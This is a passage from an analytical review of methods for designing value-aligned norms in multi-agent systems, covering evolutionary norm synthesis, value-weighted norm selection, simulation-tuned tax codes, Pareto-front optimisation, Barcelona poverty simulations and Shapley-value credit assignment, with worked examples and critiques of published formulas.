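This result is hard to interpret because of a problem in the published formula for fitness. The formula weights each reward by how common both cars' norms are, including the norm whose fitness it measures, so a norm can score badly just because it is rare. Suppose that 90% of cars never give way and 10% give way to the right. Cars in the minority earn 0.40 per encounter on average, and those in the majority earn 0.05. The formula nevertheless gives the majority's norm a fitness of 0.09 and the minority's norm 0.08.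 (In the paper's own example the two norms are equally common, so the problem does not show.)

Newcomers are usually rare, so a program using this formula would favour whatever norms were already in place. The actual program may have used a different calculation. Morales and colleagues also write that where both cars have to stop, a single car that always gives way is enough for its norm to take over. The printed formula would often prevent this.

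### Conflicts that nobody sees and norms that nobody proposes

Both the observer and the evolutionary method depend on a designer who can define what counts as a conflict. This is easy for collisions, which are visible and happen at a definite moment. The evolutionary method also assumes that the agents in a conflict caused it by their actions one tick earlier. If a badly parked van blocks the view and two other cars crash, the method will generate norms for the two cars but not for the van.

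Complaints extend the method to harms that a program cannot detect by itself, but they show what people dislike, which may differ from what harms them. If most members of an on-line community dislike a minority's opinions, their complaints could lead to a norm that bans those opinions. The norm would seem effective because the complaints would stop. Other methods learn norms from records of behaviour that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable, so they depend on the labellers' judgement.

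Competition between norms adds a further restriction, because a norm spreads only if it benefits the agents that follow it. Morales and colleagues acknowledge their method cannot produce norms for a goal the agents do not share, and suggest adding sanctions. For example, if cars lost nothing by frightening pedestrians, no norm to protect pedestrians would spread, even if the designer counted every fright as a conflict.

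A norm can also be stable and prevent every collision while treating some agents unfairly. Suppose one company's cars always approach the junction from the left and a rival's always from the right. If everyone gives way to the right, the first company's cars get 0.7 at every encounter and the rival's get 1. A car from the first company that didn't wait would crash and get 0, so it has no reason to deviate. The opposite norm is just as stable, but makes the rival's cars do all the waiting.

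If the designer defined unfairness as a conflict, for example when one company's cars have waited twice as long as the other's, the program would look for the cause in the preceding tick. It would find a car correctly giving way, because the unfairness builds up over hundreds of such ticks.

Taking turns would be fairer and would prevent just as many collisions, but the evolutionary method cannot generate this norm. Its norms can refer only to what the cars see in front of them, and a rule about turns has to refer to who waited last time. Scoring the candidates for fairness would not help, because none of the four norms available at this junction requires taking turns.

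## Selecting norms from a list by the values they support

Norms created in response to conflicts can regulate only the actions that led to those conflicts. People can propose other norms, such as a rule about taking turns, but the system may then receive far more proposals than it can adopt. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017) mention a participation website in Madrid that hosted more than two thousand local proposals. They treat choosing which norms to adopt as an optimisation problem. A policy maker lists the candidate norms, states what each costs and which values it supports, and marks the pairs that clash or overlap. A program then finds the permitted subset that best supports the values.

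### Relations between norms

Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues use airport border control as an example. One candidate norm lets all passengers cross freely. A second requires all passengers to register their passports, and a third requires them all to fill in a form with their passport details. A fourth requires the form only from local passengers, and a fifth only from visitors.

Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible, as free crossing is with compulsory registration. They are substitutable if they serve the same purpose. Passengers could both register and fill in the form, but the authority needs only one of these to know who is crossing. One norm generalises another if it covers everything the other does, as the form for everyone covers the form for visitors. The program may not select exclusive or substitutable norms together, or a general norm along with its special cases. It also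 may not select all the special cases of a general norm.

The policy maker has to supply the relations between norms, because the program does not interpret their wording. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an acceptable set that combines free crossing for everyone with the form for locals. These two norms contradict each other for local passengers, but the program accepts them together because the list marks free crossing as incompatible only with the norms that apply to everyone. The paper leaves discovering relations automatically to future work.

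### A yes-or-no variable for each norm

A linear program maximises a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Here each candidate norm i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the program selects the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Let cᵢ be the norm's cost, b the budget, and uᵢ the norm's total value support, which is its support for each value multiplied by the weight of that value and added up. In its simplest form, the problem is:

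maximise u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + uₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ b

and xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every exclusive pair i and j

The last constraint stops the two variables from both being 1. The same constraint works for substitutable norms and for a general norm paired with one of its special cases.

Suppose the hospital with the delivery robots has a budget of 3 and three candidate norms to choose from. Norm 1 obliges robots to record video at all times, which supports safety by 3 and costs 2. Norm 2 forbids robots to record video, which supports privacy by 2 and costs 1. Norm 3 keeps robots away from open ward doors, which supports both safety and privacy by 1 and costs 1. The hospital cannot adopt Norms 1 and 2 together.

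With weights of 2 for safety and 1 for privacy, the norms are worth 6, 2 and 3, so the program maximises 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. With weights of 1 for safety and 3 for privacy, it maximises 3x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₃.

| Selected norms | Cost | Score with safety 2, privacy 1 | Score with safety 1, privacy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 | **9** | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 | **10** |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Not allowed (exclusive) | Not allowed (exclusive) |
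| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | Not allowed (over budget) | Not allowed (over budget) |

The choice changes when privacy has one and a half times the weight of safety. With weights of 2 for safety and 3 for privacy, for example, the two permitted pairs tie at 11. Norms 1 and 2 together would score 12, but a robot can't both record and not record.

The published version limits support to between −1 and 1, where a negative figure means the norm demotes the value. Dividing the example's support figures by 3 would fit them into this range without changing either result. The objective also rewards low cost and "representation", which counts the candidates that the selected norms include or generalise. The policy maker decides how much weight to give to value support, cost and representation.

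Rewarding representation makes sense if every candidate norm is worth having, as Serramia and colleagues assume, but it conflicts with Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's preference for the law that constrains agents least. Adding up support also counts some benefits twice. If two norms would prevent the same ten collisions, the sum includes those collisions once for each norm, unless someone has marked the norms as substitutable.

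### From preferences to weights

In the 2018 method, the policy maker ranks the values without having to choose weights like 2 and 1, and may leave some pairs unranked. The program calculates each value's weight by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the weights of the values ranked immediately below it. A preferred value therefore always outweighs the values below it, and the random numbers make ties unlikely.

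The outcome can also depend on the random numbers. When the hospital ranks privacy above safety, the program selects norms 2 and 3 only if the weight of privacy is more than 1.5 times the weight of safety. If the numbers are drawn uniformly, this happens in three quarters of draws. In the remaining quarter, the program selects norms 1 and 3, although the hospital's preferences haven't changed.

In the paper's own example, the reported best set of norms is correct only if the program ignores demotion. Free crossing fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, while the other norms do the reverse. For a society that prefers free movement, Serramia and colleagues report that the best set is free crossing plus the form for either locals or visitors. But with weights of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, free crossing scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the form scores 1 − 2 = −1, so free crossing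 alone should be the best set.

### How long the program takes

Serramia and colleagues proved that the selection problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as Shoham and Tennenholtz's search for a useful social law. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no two linked. If each point is a norm and each link joins two exclusive norms, a program that selected norms quickly could also solve this problem quickly.

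In a test on 27,000 randomly generated problems with about 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms, commercial software on an ordinary PC solved the hardest types in an average of 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds respectively. The problems included costs and representation but not values.

Difficulty depended mainly on the ratio of generalisations to exclusive pairs. When the program selects a general norm, it can discard every norm that the general one covers, which shortens the search. Exclusive pairs make the program compare more alternatives, and solving times rose steeply as the ratio approached zero. A larger budget made the problems only slightly harder.

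Serramia and colleagues then added values to the hardest type of problem, in which no norm generalises another. The median times were:

| How norms relate to values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 s | 6.28 s | 199 s |
| Assigned at random | 1.67 s | 6.82 s | 227 s |
| 20% of norms support the most preferred values, 80% the least preferred | 1.67 s | 6.37 s | 191 s |

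Including values increased the solving time by at most 14%. It sometimes reduced the time, because norms that support only unimportant values are easy to rule out. The problems are hardest when many norms have similar support. The tests did not cover partial support or demotion, since every support figure was 1.

These sizes are realistic for public consultations. Serramia and colleagues mention a French website where citizens had made 1,411 proposals in 11 consultations. They did not run the program on those proposals, which would have required someone to first state each proposal's cost, relations to other proposals and value support.

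### Ranking values instead of weighing them

A policy maker may be sure that a norm supports safety but not know whether to set the degree of support at 0.6 or 0.7. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) therefore developed a method that needs no such figures. They also wanted to correct the earlier method's bias towards values that many norms support.

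A larger airport example illustrates the bias towards sets with more norms. One norm allows free crossing and six others support safety. The policy maker prefers free movement, giving it a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Free crossing scores 2, but three compatible safety norms together score 3 and are selected. This comparison leaves out demotion, the negative effect a norm can have on a value. If the safety norms counted fully against free movement, free crossing would win. The bias remains, however, when norms have no effect on the preferred value. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar call these norms "mediocre" and point out that enough of them can outscore a norm that promotes the society's most preferred value.

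The qualitative method needs only a ranking of the values, in which ties are allowed, and a yes or no for whether each norm promotes each value. It first ranks the individual norms. A norm that promotes the top value ranks above one that doesn't, and lower values matter only if two norms tie on the higher ones. The method then ranks sets of norms. The set with more top-ranked norms ranks higher, and if two sets have equally many, the method compares them on the next rank. The first step uses a published procedure called lex-cel, and Serramia and colleagues named the second anti-lex-cel.

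Even seven norms can form 128 different sets, so the program doesn't write out the whole ranking of sets. Instead, it solves a linear program in which each norm in the lowest rank has a weight of 1, and each norm in a higher rank has a weight one greater than the total for all lower-ranked norms. In the airport example, free crossing has a weight of 7 and the six safety norms have a weight of 1 each. Free crossing outweighs all six together, and the program selects it alone.

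At the hospital, norm 3 ranks first because it promotes both values. If the hospital prefers safety, norm 1 ranks second and norm 2 third, so norm 3 scores 4, norm 1 scores 2 and norm 2 scores 1. Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, extend the method to other constraints, such as a budget. With the budget of 3, norms 1 and 3 are selected because they total 6, while norms 2 and 3 total 5. If the hospital prefers privacy, these totals are reversed and norms 2 and 3 are selected. Both results match the earlier ones, but this method doesn't require weights or support figures.

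With a smaller budget, the qualitative method can choose norms that support the preferred value less. If the hospital prefers safety but has only 2 to spend, it can afford either norm 1 alone, which supports safety by 3, or norms 2 and 3 together, which support it by only 1. The qualitative method chooses norms 2 and 3, by a score of 5 to 2, because it records that norms 1 and 3 both promote safety but not by how much. The earlier method, with weights of 2 and 1, would choose norm 1 by 6 to 5.

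Serramia and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that the method ignores degrees of support. It also ignores demotion, so a norm that promotes safety ranks equally high whether or not it harms privacy. A third problem is that the method cannot handle features that belong only to a whole set. Their example is the gender balance of a group of candidates. Similarly, several norms may each put a small burden on the same people and be unfair only in combination. *Value-aligned AI* suggests replacing the yes-or-no judgement of support with labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion, which would address the first two problems but not the third.

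Long rankings may also cause numerical errors. The coefficients at least double from each rank to the next, so if 60 norms all had different ranks, the top norm's coefficient would be at least 2⁵⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic cannot reliably represent a difference of 1 in a total that large, so a low-ranked norm might add nothing to the total.

### Stated support and actual effects

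Montes and Sierra's objection to judging norms by their content applies to both methods, because neither checks the declared support, whether a number or a qualitative yes, against outcomes. The hospital assumed that constant recording supports safety by 3, but if nobody watches the video, recording may not prevent any collisions. The program would still select norm 1, because it takes the figure as an input and doesn't test it.

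In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues assume that the policy maker knows the domain well enough to say which norms promote which values. They also write that even their numerical method should not count as strict consequentialism. Their approach leaves open where a policy maker should get the figures for that method.

One answer comes from Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, who derive support from moral judgements about actions. For each value, the policy maker rates how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. An obligation's support for the value is half the difference:

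support = (rating for performing − rating for skipping) / 2

A prohibition gets the opposite of the figure for an obligation of the same action, and the policy maker chooses what fraction of the obligation's figure a permission gets. An obligation and a prohibition of the same action therefore cannot both count as promoting the same value under this formula.

In the example, agents find rubbish in their path. For civility, cleaning it up rates 0.8 and leaving it rates 0, so an obligation to clean up supports civility by 0.4. For timeliness, the ratings are −0.5 and 0.5, so the obligation's support is −0.5. Civility has a weight of 2 and timeliness a weight of 1, which gives the norm a score of 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all visible rubbish scores 0, and permission to kick rubbish aside scores −1, so the program selects the first norm. If people rated cleaning up at 0.4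 for civility instead of 0.8, that norm's score would fall to −0.1 and the program would not select it.

These ratings are still assumptions, about actions rather than norms, but people can read them, dispute them and see what would change if they were different. They can also focus on the figures that could change the decision. With weights of 2 and 1 and a budget of 3, the hospital's choice stays the same unless norm 1's support for safety is below 1, so nobody needs to settle whether it is 2.5 or 3.

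Stated figures are most useful where no trustworthy simulation exists. Serramia and colleagues apply their method to laws on divorce and on adoption by homosexual couples, using data from the European Values Study, a large survey of citizens' values. A simulation of how such laws would affect a country over decades would rest on assumptions at least as doubtful as the stated figures, and most citizens would find those assumptions harder to examine. The hospital has little reason to rely on stated figures for robots in a corridor, because it can simulate collisions or count them.

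Debate can correct only the errors that somebody notices. *Value-aligned AI* mistakenly describes compulsory passport checks as supporting free movement, and free crossing as supporting safety. A program given those inputs would impose passport checks on a society that prefers free movement. Most readers would spot this mistake without a simulation, but they could not tell by reading whether anyone watches the hospital's video.

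## Tuning norms by simulation and optimisation

Even if the hospital simulates collisions instead of relying on stated figures, it still has to choose which speed limits to test. One metre per second was just a round number. A limit of 0.9 or 1.2 might work better, and nobody can list every possible limit. Montes and Sierra write such a rule once, as a parametric norm whose quantities are left open. A program then fills in values, simulates the result, and keeps adjusting the values to raise the alignment score.

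### The tax model

Montes and Sierra's method has four steps, which they illustrate with a simulated society of 200 agents. They stress that the society is a toy example and does not reflect actual tax policy.

The first step is to choose the variables that describe a state, which here are each agent's wealth and wealth group. Agents start with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. At the start and after every round, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40.

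The second step is to write the parametric norms. The tax model has four:

| Norm | What it sets | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Fraction of wealth that each group pays per round | Five rates, each from 0 to 100% |
| Redistribution | Share of the common fund that each group gets back | Five shares that add up to 100% |
| Detection | Chance of catching an evader in a round | 0 to 50% |
| Fine | Extra fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax | 0 to 100% |

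Ten agents are evaders that try to skip every payment, and the other 190 always pay. No agent can pay more than it owns. The fund grows by 5% before the authority pays it out, and evaders receive their group's share like everyone else. A complete tax code consists of 12 numbers.

The third step is to define the value functions. Equality is 1 − 2 × Gini, as in the earlier example with four agents. Fairness depends on how many evaders end up in the poorest group:

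fairness = 2 × (fraction of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

The fairness score is −1 if none of the ten evaders are in the poorest group, and each evader there adds 0.2, up to 1 if all ten are. Before any tax, about two are there by chance, so the initial score is about −0.6. The initial equality score is 0.34. The fairness formula suits only this population. With 50 evaders, at most 40 could fit into the poorest group, so the score could never exceed 0.6.

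The last step is to choose a search algorithm and run it once for each value.

### Breeding tax codes

Alignment scores come from simulation, so Montes and Sierra have no convenient equation for working out whether raising a particular tax rate would help. They therefore use a genetic algorithm, which needs only the scores. It starts with 100 random tax codes and scores each one by simulating 500 paths of 10 rounds. To choose a parent, it draws two codes at random and keeps the one with the higher score. It chooses a second parent the same way and mixes the two parents.

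A child's figures usually lie between those of its parents but can fall slightly outside. If one parent taxes a group at 20% and the other at 40%, the child's rate can be anything from 15% to 45%. The children replace the old generation, except that the five best old codes take the place of the five worst new ones. The search stops when a code scores above 0.9, when 50 generations in a row bring no improvement, or after 500 generations.

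The searches produced these codes, with rates and shares listed from the poorest group to the richest:

| Optimised for | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both, multiplied | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

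The first two codes were good enough to pass 0.9, but better ones may exist, even though Montes and Sierra call these codes optimal. Many others would probably have passed too, so the details mean little. For example, the equality code gives the second-richest group a larger share of the fund than the poorest, which equality hardly requires. The combined search never reached 0.9, so it must have stopped at one of the other two limits, with 0.66 as its best score.

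### What the formulas left out

The equality code taxes all groups at fairly similar rates, so richer agents pay more money, and then returns similar amounts to most groups. As a result, nearly everyone ends up with about the same wealth, except the evaders. In any round the authority catches fewer than half of them, and the rest pay nothing but still collect from the fund. In the simulated history that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders became the richest agents in the society.

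The evaders' enrichment barely affects the Gini index, because they make up only 5% of the population. If 190 agents owned 50 coins each and the ten evaders owned 100 each, the index would be about 0.045 and the equality score 0.91, which is high enough to end the search. Montes and Sierra concede in the 2021 version of their work that the enrichment of evaders "goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce".

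The fairness code has the opposite fault. It taxes the two richest groups at 72% and 66%. With the fine added, an evader caught in either group owes more than it owns, so it loses everything and drops into the poorest group. That group's 40 members share 2% of the fund, so the evader has little chance of recovering. About 96.5% of evaders finish in the poorest group.

But 30 of the 40 places in that group always go to agents that have paid all their taxes, and these agents get the same small share as the evaders. A member of the middle group receives 21 times as much. Montes and Sierra report that the code impoverished many law-abiding agents, and that most of these agents finished in the lower half of the wealth range. The formula did not penalise this outcome, because it counts only evaders. It also uses only their wealth rank, so an evader with one coin less than everyone else counts as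 fully punished.

Combining the values helped to some extent. The combined code has the highest fine, which hurts only evaders. Montes and Sierra suggest that it relies on fines because the equality formula penalises wider damage. A second formula can penalise harms that the first misses, but any harm that neither formula measures still goes unpenalised.

The algorithm worked as designed in each case. It scored thousands of codes and kept those that scored highest, which makes it good at finding codes that satisfy the formula without serving the value. A committee asked to make taxation fairer would be unlikely to propose giving the poorest fifth 2% of the fund. A formula adequate for comparing a few norms written by people may therefore be too weak to guide a search. Montes and Sierra noticed the problem because they plotted where individual evaders ended up, which the scores did not show.

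The same thing seems to have happened in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026), which tunes two taxes and a cap in Sugarscape, a well-known simulation of agents that gather and trade resources. The policy with the highest welfare score had a survival rate of 0.08, so a high score did not depend on most agents surviving.

### Optimising several values at once

Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023), keep each value's score separate and search for a range of compromises, whereas multiplying two scores settles the trade-off between them before anyone has seen the options. Their method relies on dominance, where one norm set dominates another if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The norm sets that no other set dominates form the Pareto front.

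Suppose the hospital simulates four rules for its robots:

| Rule | Safety | Punctuality | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.8 m/s | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Limit of 1.0 m/s | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Limit of 1.2 m/s | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Stop at every door | 0.7 | 0.4 | No |

The 1.0 m/s limit is better than the last rule on both values, so the hospital can discard the last rule without deciding how much punctuality is worth. It does have to decide that to choose among the other three.

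Riad and colleagues adapted the tax model so that different groups hold different values. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest group wants the largest possible share of total wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the fund, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest group has no value of its own, which lets the researchers see how other groups' values affect it.

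They ran four evolutionary algorithms 30 times each, on this scenario and on a simpler one with only equality and fairness. They compared the fronts partly by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a front dominates. With two values, NSGA-II did best, averaging 0.90, while MOMBI2 scored only 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD led, and MOMBI2 was practically level with it at 0.38. NSGA-II came last with 0.32, so a designer who chose an algorithm by testing on the simpler problem would have picked the worst one for the harder problem.

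The simulated citizens then vote for one code from the front. Each citizen picks a norm at random and votes for the code with the highest figure for that norm, using its own group's figure where groups differ. Taken literally, this means a citizen who picks the tax norm votes for the highest tax on itself. The vote also ignores the citizens' values. In the five-value scenario, the winning code taxes the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of all, although a low rate was all that group wanted.

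In the two-value scenario, the code that Riad and colleagues highlight scores 0.80 for fairness and 0.86 for equality. They present this as an improvement on Montes and Sierra's single-value codes, but the comparison is unfair because the new code breaks the scenario's limits. It catches evaders 92% of the time, above the 50% cap, and its shares of the fund add up to 276%. The program may have rescaled the shares before using them, but in the five-value scenario the second-richest group supposedly gains 105% of the money available for redistribution, which suggests that the program paid out more than the government had. Near-certain detection also makes it much easier to push evaders into the poorest group.

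These errors do not affect the case for computing a front. But any faults in the formulas carry over to the front, and people choosing from it see only the scores unless someone also shows them what happened to the agents.

### Policies on poverty in Barcelona

In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) simulated six policies that were in force or under discussion in Barcelona. They wanted to find out whether policies that discriminate against poor people are associated with greater inequality. With help from organisations that work with homeless people, they labelled three discriminatory: fines for sleeping on the street or committing a minor crime, prison for people who cannot pay the fine, and eviction of people who have run out of money. The other three were unemployment benefit, a minimum income, and housing for homeless people.

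The simulation has 100 agents, with ages, incomes, rents and other attributes drawn from statistics for four districts. Each agent has needs, such as food, shelter and company, which become more urgent the longer it neglects them. When it is free to choose, it picks the action it expects to satisfy its most urgent and important needs. Money limits its choices, so an agent that cannot afford food cannot go shopping. Each run covers four months.

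Each policy is either in force or not, which gives 64 combinations. Aguilera and colleagues could therefore simulate all of them, ten times each, without a search algorithm. If each policy had an amount with ten possible settings, there would be a million combinations.

The Gini index ranged from 0.405, with the three supportive policies, to 0.600, with every policy except unemployment benefit. Compared with no policies, the three supportive ones together lowered the index by 18.8%, and the three discriminatory ones raised it by 20.8%. These results are weak evidence that discrimination itself increases inequality, because the supportive policies give poor agents money or homes, and the discriminatory ones take money, homes or freedom away from them. The index would move in these directions in almost any simulation of such policies.

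Unemployment benefit was the only policy that lowered the index on its own. The minimum income and the housing policy each raised it by about 3.5%, yet the most equal combination includes both. One reason is that receiving housing changes an agent's status from homeless to unemployed, which qualifies it for unemployment benefit. A program that added up the policies' separate effects, as the selection methods in the previous section add up support, would have rejected housing.

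This interaction may not exist in the real city, though. The paper describes unemployment benefit as depending on past contributions, but the simplified code it includes checks only whether the agent is unemployed. Many people who have lived on the street would presumably lack these contributions. The 3.5% rise is also uncertain, because it amounts to less than 0.02 on the Gini index, about the same as the standard deviation that Aguilera and colleagues report for the most and least equal combinations.

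### Cost and luck

Under Montes and Sierra's settings, scoring one tax code takes 5,000 simulated rounds, scoring a generation takes 500,000, and a full search of 500 generations would take 250 million. This is feasible only because each round involves simple arithmetic for each agent. If each of the 200 agents were a language model queried once per round, scoring a single tax code would take a million queries. Montes and Sierra warn that even a fairly small number of norms can make the search require a prohibitive amount of computation.

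One way to reduce computation is to simulate fewer candidates. *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores obtained so far to choose which policy to simulate next. It favours policies whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. Another way is to start with a cruder simulation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recommends using simple mathematical models to find the settings where risks concentrate, and reserving computationally intensive simulations with language-model agents for those settings.

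Simulating fewer paths per candidate would also save time, but it makes the scores less reliable, and a search is especially sensitive to this because it picks the highest score. Suppose 100 tax codes all have a true fairness score of 0.89, just below the threshold for stopping the search. If evaders' outcomes are independent, the highest estimated score will be about 0.91 with 500 paths per code, which passes the threshold, and about 0.98 with 10 paths.

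Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) studies it in a simulation that assigns refugees to places where they are likely to find work, comparing the predicted and actual performance of the policy that looked best. The simplest precaution is to simulate the winning norm set again on new paths and report only the second score. With 500 paths the distortion is small, so it probably affects Montes and Sierra's results less than the choice of formula does.

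### Agents that react to the norms

Simulating more paths cannot correct a model whose agents behave unrealistically. In the tax model, the 190 law-abiding agents pay in full whether the rate is 1% or 79%. They have no earnings, so high taxes cannot discourage them from earning. Money grows only while it is in the common fund, so higher taxes make the society richer.

The equality code would be particularly vulnerable if agents could learn, because it makes evasion profitable. Agents that copied their most successful neighbours would stop paying, just as the simulated cars in Morales and colleagues' experiments adopted whichever norms gave them higher payoffs. The authority would then have to fund redistribution mainly from the evaders it caught. Montes and Sierra left agents' reasoning out of the model to keep the example simple. Aguilera and colleagues likewise assume that all agents know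 the policies and comply with them, and that enforcement is flawless.

A follow-up paper, *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025), proposes using agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that bring rewards. An agent's urgent needs would determine its short-term rewards, and its values would determine its long-term ones. A homeless agent might therefore look for shelter tonight but still avoid social services.

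The proposal would also measure success by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do, rather than by their wealth. Owning a bicycle, for example, does not help someone who cannot ride or who lives where cycling is forbidden. Under this measure, a policy could score well without changing anyone's wealth. The proposal describes a framework and does not yet report which policies it would favour.

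Other projects use language models as the agents. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner proposes a tax schedule based on US federal tax brackets, and simulated workers with different personalities adapt to it for a "tax year" before the planner revises it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and has to anticipate the followers' response. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes, and reports greater equality without a substantial loss of productivity. A planner that sees how workers respond can discover that a tax discourages work, which Montes and Sierra's search could not.

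The simulated workers may not respond as real ones would. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that modellers of conventional agents have to anticipate every relevant influence on behaviour and write it into the rules. Language models avoid this work, but most simulations that use them are not calibrated against observed behaviour. Designers who use these models therefore rely on assumptions that are harder to inspect than written rules.

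A system that consists entirely of software has an advantage here because its designers can run the actual agents in the simulation. The hospital could test a speed limit with the robots' own control programs if the companies agreed to share them. But it would still have to guess how staff and visitors move, which affects near-collisions as much as the robots' movements do.

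## Analysing a norm set before adopting it

Suppose the hospital's search produces a complete set of norms for the corridor, with an alignment of 0.9 for safety. Before adopting it, the hospital would want to know which norms produce this score, because it could drop any that contribute nothing. It would also want to know how the set affects punctuality and whether a robot could still hit someone in a case too rare to affect the average. Montes and Sierra developed measures of a norm's contribution and of a norm set's effect on other values. Ruling out rare failures requires a different method, from logic.

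### Dividing the credit among norms

The simplest way to measure a norm's contribution is to remove it and see how far the alignment falls. But this counts some effects twice when norms depend on each other. Suppose a tax code's fairness score is −0.6 with neither detection nor fines, −0.2 with detection alone, −0.6 with fines alone (because the authority catches nobody), and 0.4 with both. Removing detection lowers the score by 1.0 and removing fines lowers it by 0.6. These add up to 1.6, although the two norms together raise the score by only 1.0.

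Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value instead, a method from game theory for dividing a joint profit among partners. A program adds the norms one at a time, records how much each one changes the alignment when it joins, and averages these changes over every possible order:

Shapley value of norm n = average over all orders of [Algn(earlier norms and n) − Algn(earlier norms)]

If detection comes first, it adds 0.4 and fines then add 0.6. If fines come first, they add nothing and detection then adds 1.0. The averages are 0.7 for detection and 0.3 for fines, which add up to the joint gain of 1.0.

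Four norms can be ordered in 24 ways, but these orders involve only 16 different sets of norms, so the program has to simulate only 16. The number of sets doubles with each extra norm and passes a million at 20 norms.

The simulation needs a value for every quantity in a parametric norm, even when the norm is left out. Montes and Sierra therefore define a baseline, a group of settings under which nothing changes. In their tax model, the baseline sets the tax rates, the chance of detection and the fine to 0, and splits the common fund equally among the five wealth groups. A norm counts as absent when its quantities have their baseline settings. The Shapley values then add up to the gain over the baseline.

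These are the values for the three tax codes that the search found, each judged by the value it was optimised for:

| Norm | Equality code | Fairness code | Combined code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum of the figures above | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Alignment of the code minus baseline | 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61 | 0.93 + 0.59 = 1.52 | 0.66 + 0.22 = 0.88 |

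The sums match for equality and fairness. For the combined code, Montes and Sierra give a sum of 0.88, but their printed figures add up to 0.83. Rounding can explain a gap of less than 0.03, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Montes and Sierra call the tax norm's zero surprising. If that is the misprint, the correct figure would be about 0.05.

A designer could have seen from the fairness column that the fairness code might have a problem. Taxation and redistribution apply to evaders and honest agents alike, yet together they account for 42% of the gain on a score meant to measure the punishment of evaders. That would have been a good reason to check how the code affected honest agents, many of whom it impoverished.

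The equality column, which is easier to misread, gives taxation most of the credit and redistribution almost none. Montes and Sierra take this as support for their view that inequality shrinks as soon as the authority collects the taxes, but the choice of baseline is a more likely explanation. A 20% tax on the four agents with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins leaves them with 8, 16, 24 and 32, and the Gini index stays at 0.25. It falls to 0.20 only when each agent gets 5 coins back. But the baseline already splits the fund equally, and the equality code's shares are not far from equal, so switching to the code's redistribution norm changes little, and taxation is credited with the effect of both steps.

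The choice of baseline affects how credit is divided between the norms. Suppose the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest agent. This also meets Montes and Sierra's requirement, because it changes nothing as long as nobody pays tax. Adding the tax alone would leave the four agents with 8, 16, 24 and 52 coins and lower the equality score from 0.5 to 0.3. Adding equal redistribution would then raise it to 0.6. In the opposite order, redistribution would change nothing because the fund is empty, and the tax would then raise the score by 0.1. The Shapley values would be −0.05 for taxation and 0.15 for redistribution, compared with 0.1 and 0 when the baseline is equal sharing, although the norms and the outcome are the same. Montes and Sierra offer no systematic way to choose a baseline.

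### Zero scores and monotone norm sets

A null norm never changes the alignment, whichever other norms are present, so its Shapley value is 0. But a norm can also have a Shapley value of 0 because adding it helps in some orders and does harm in others. If the printed zero is correct, taxation in the combined code is probably an example. If the authority introduces taxes before it can catch evaders, the evaders pay nothing, collect their shares and grow rich, which lowers the alignment. If detection and fines are already in place, taxes reduce inequality while many evaders still end up poor, which raises the alignment. A designer who abolished the tax because its Shapley value is 0 would lose this benefit.

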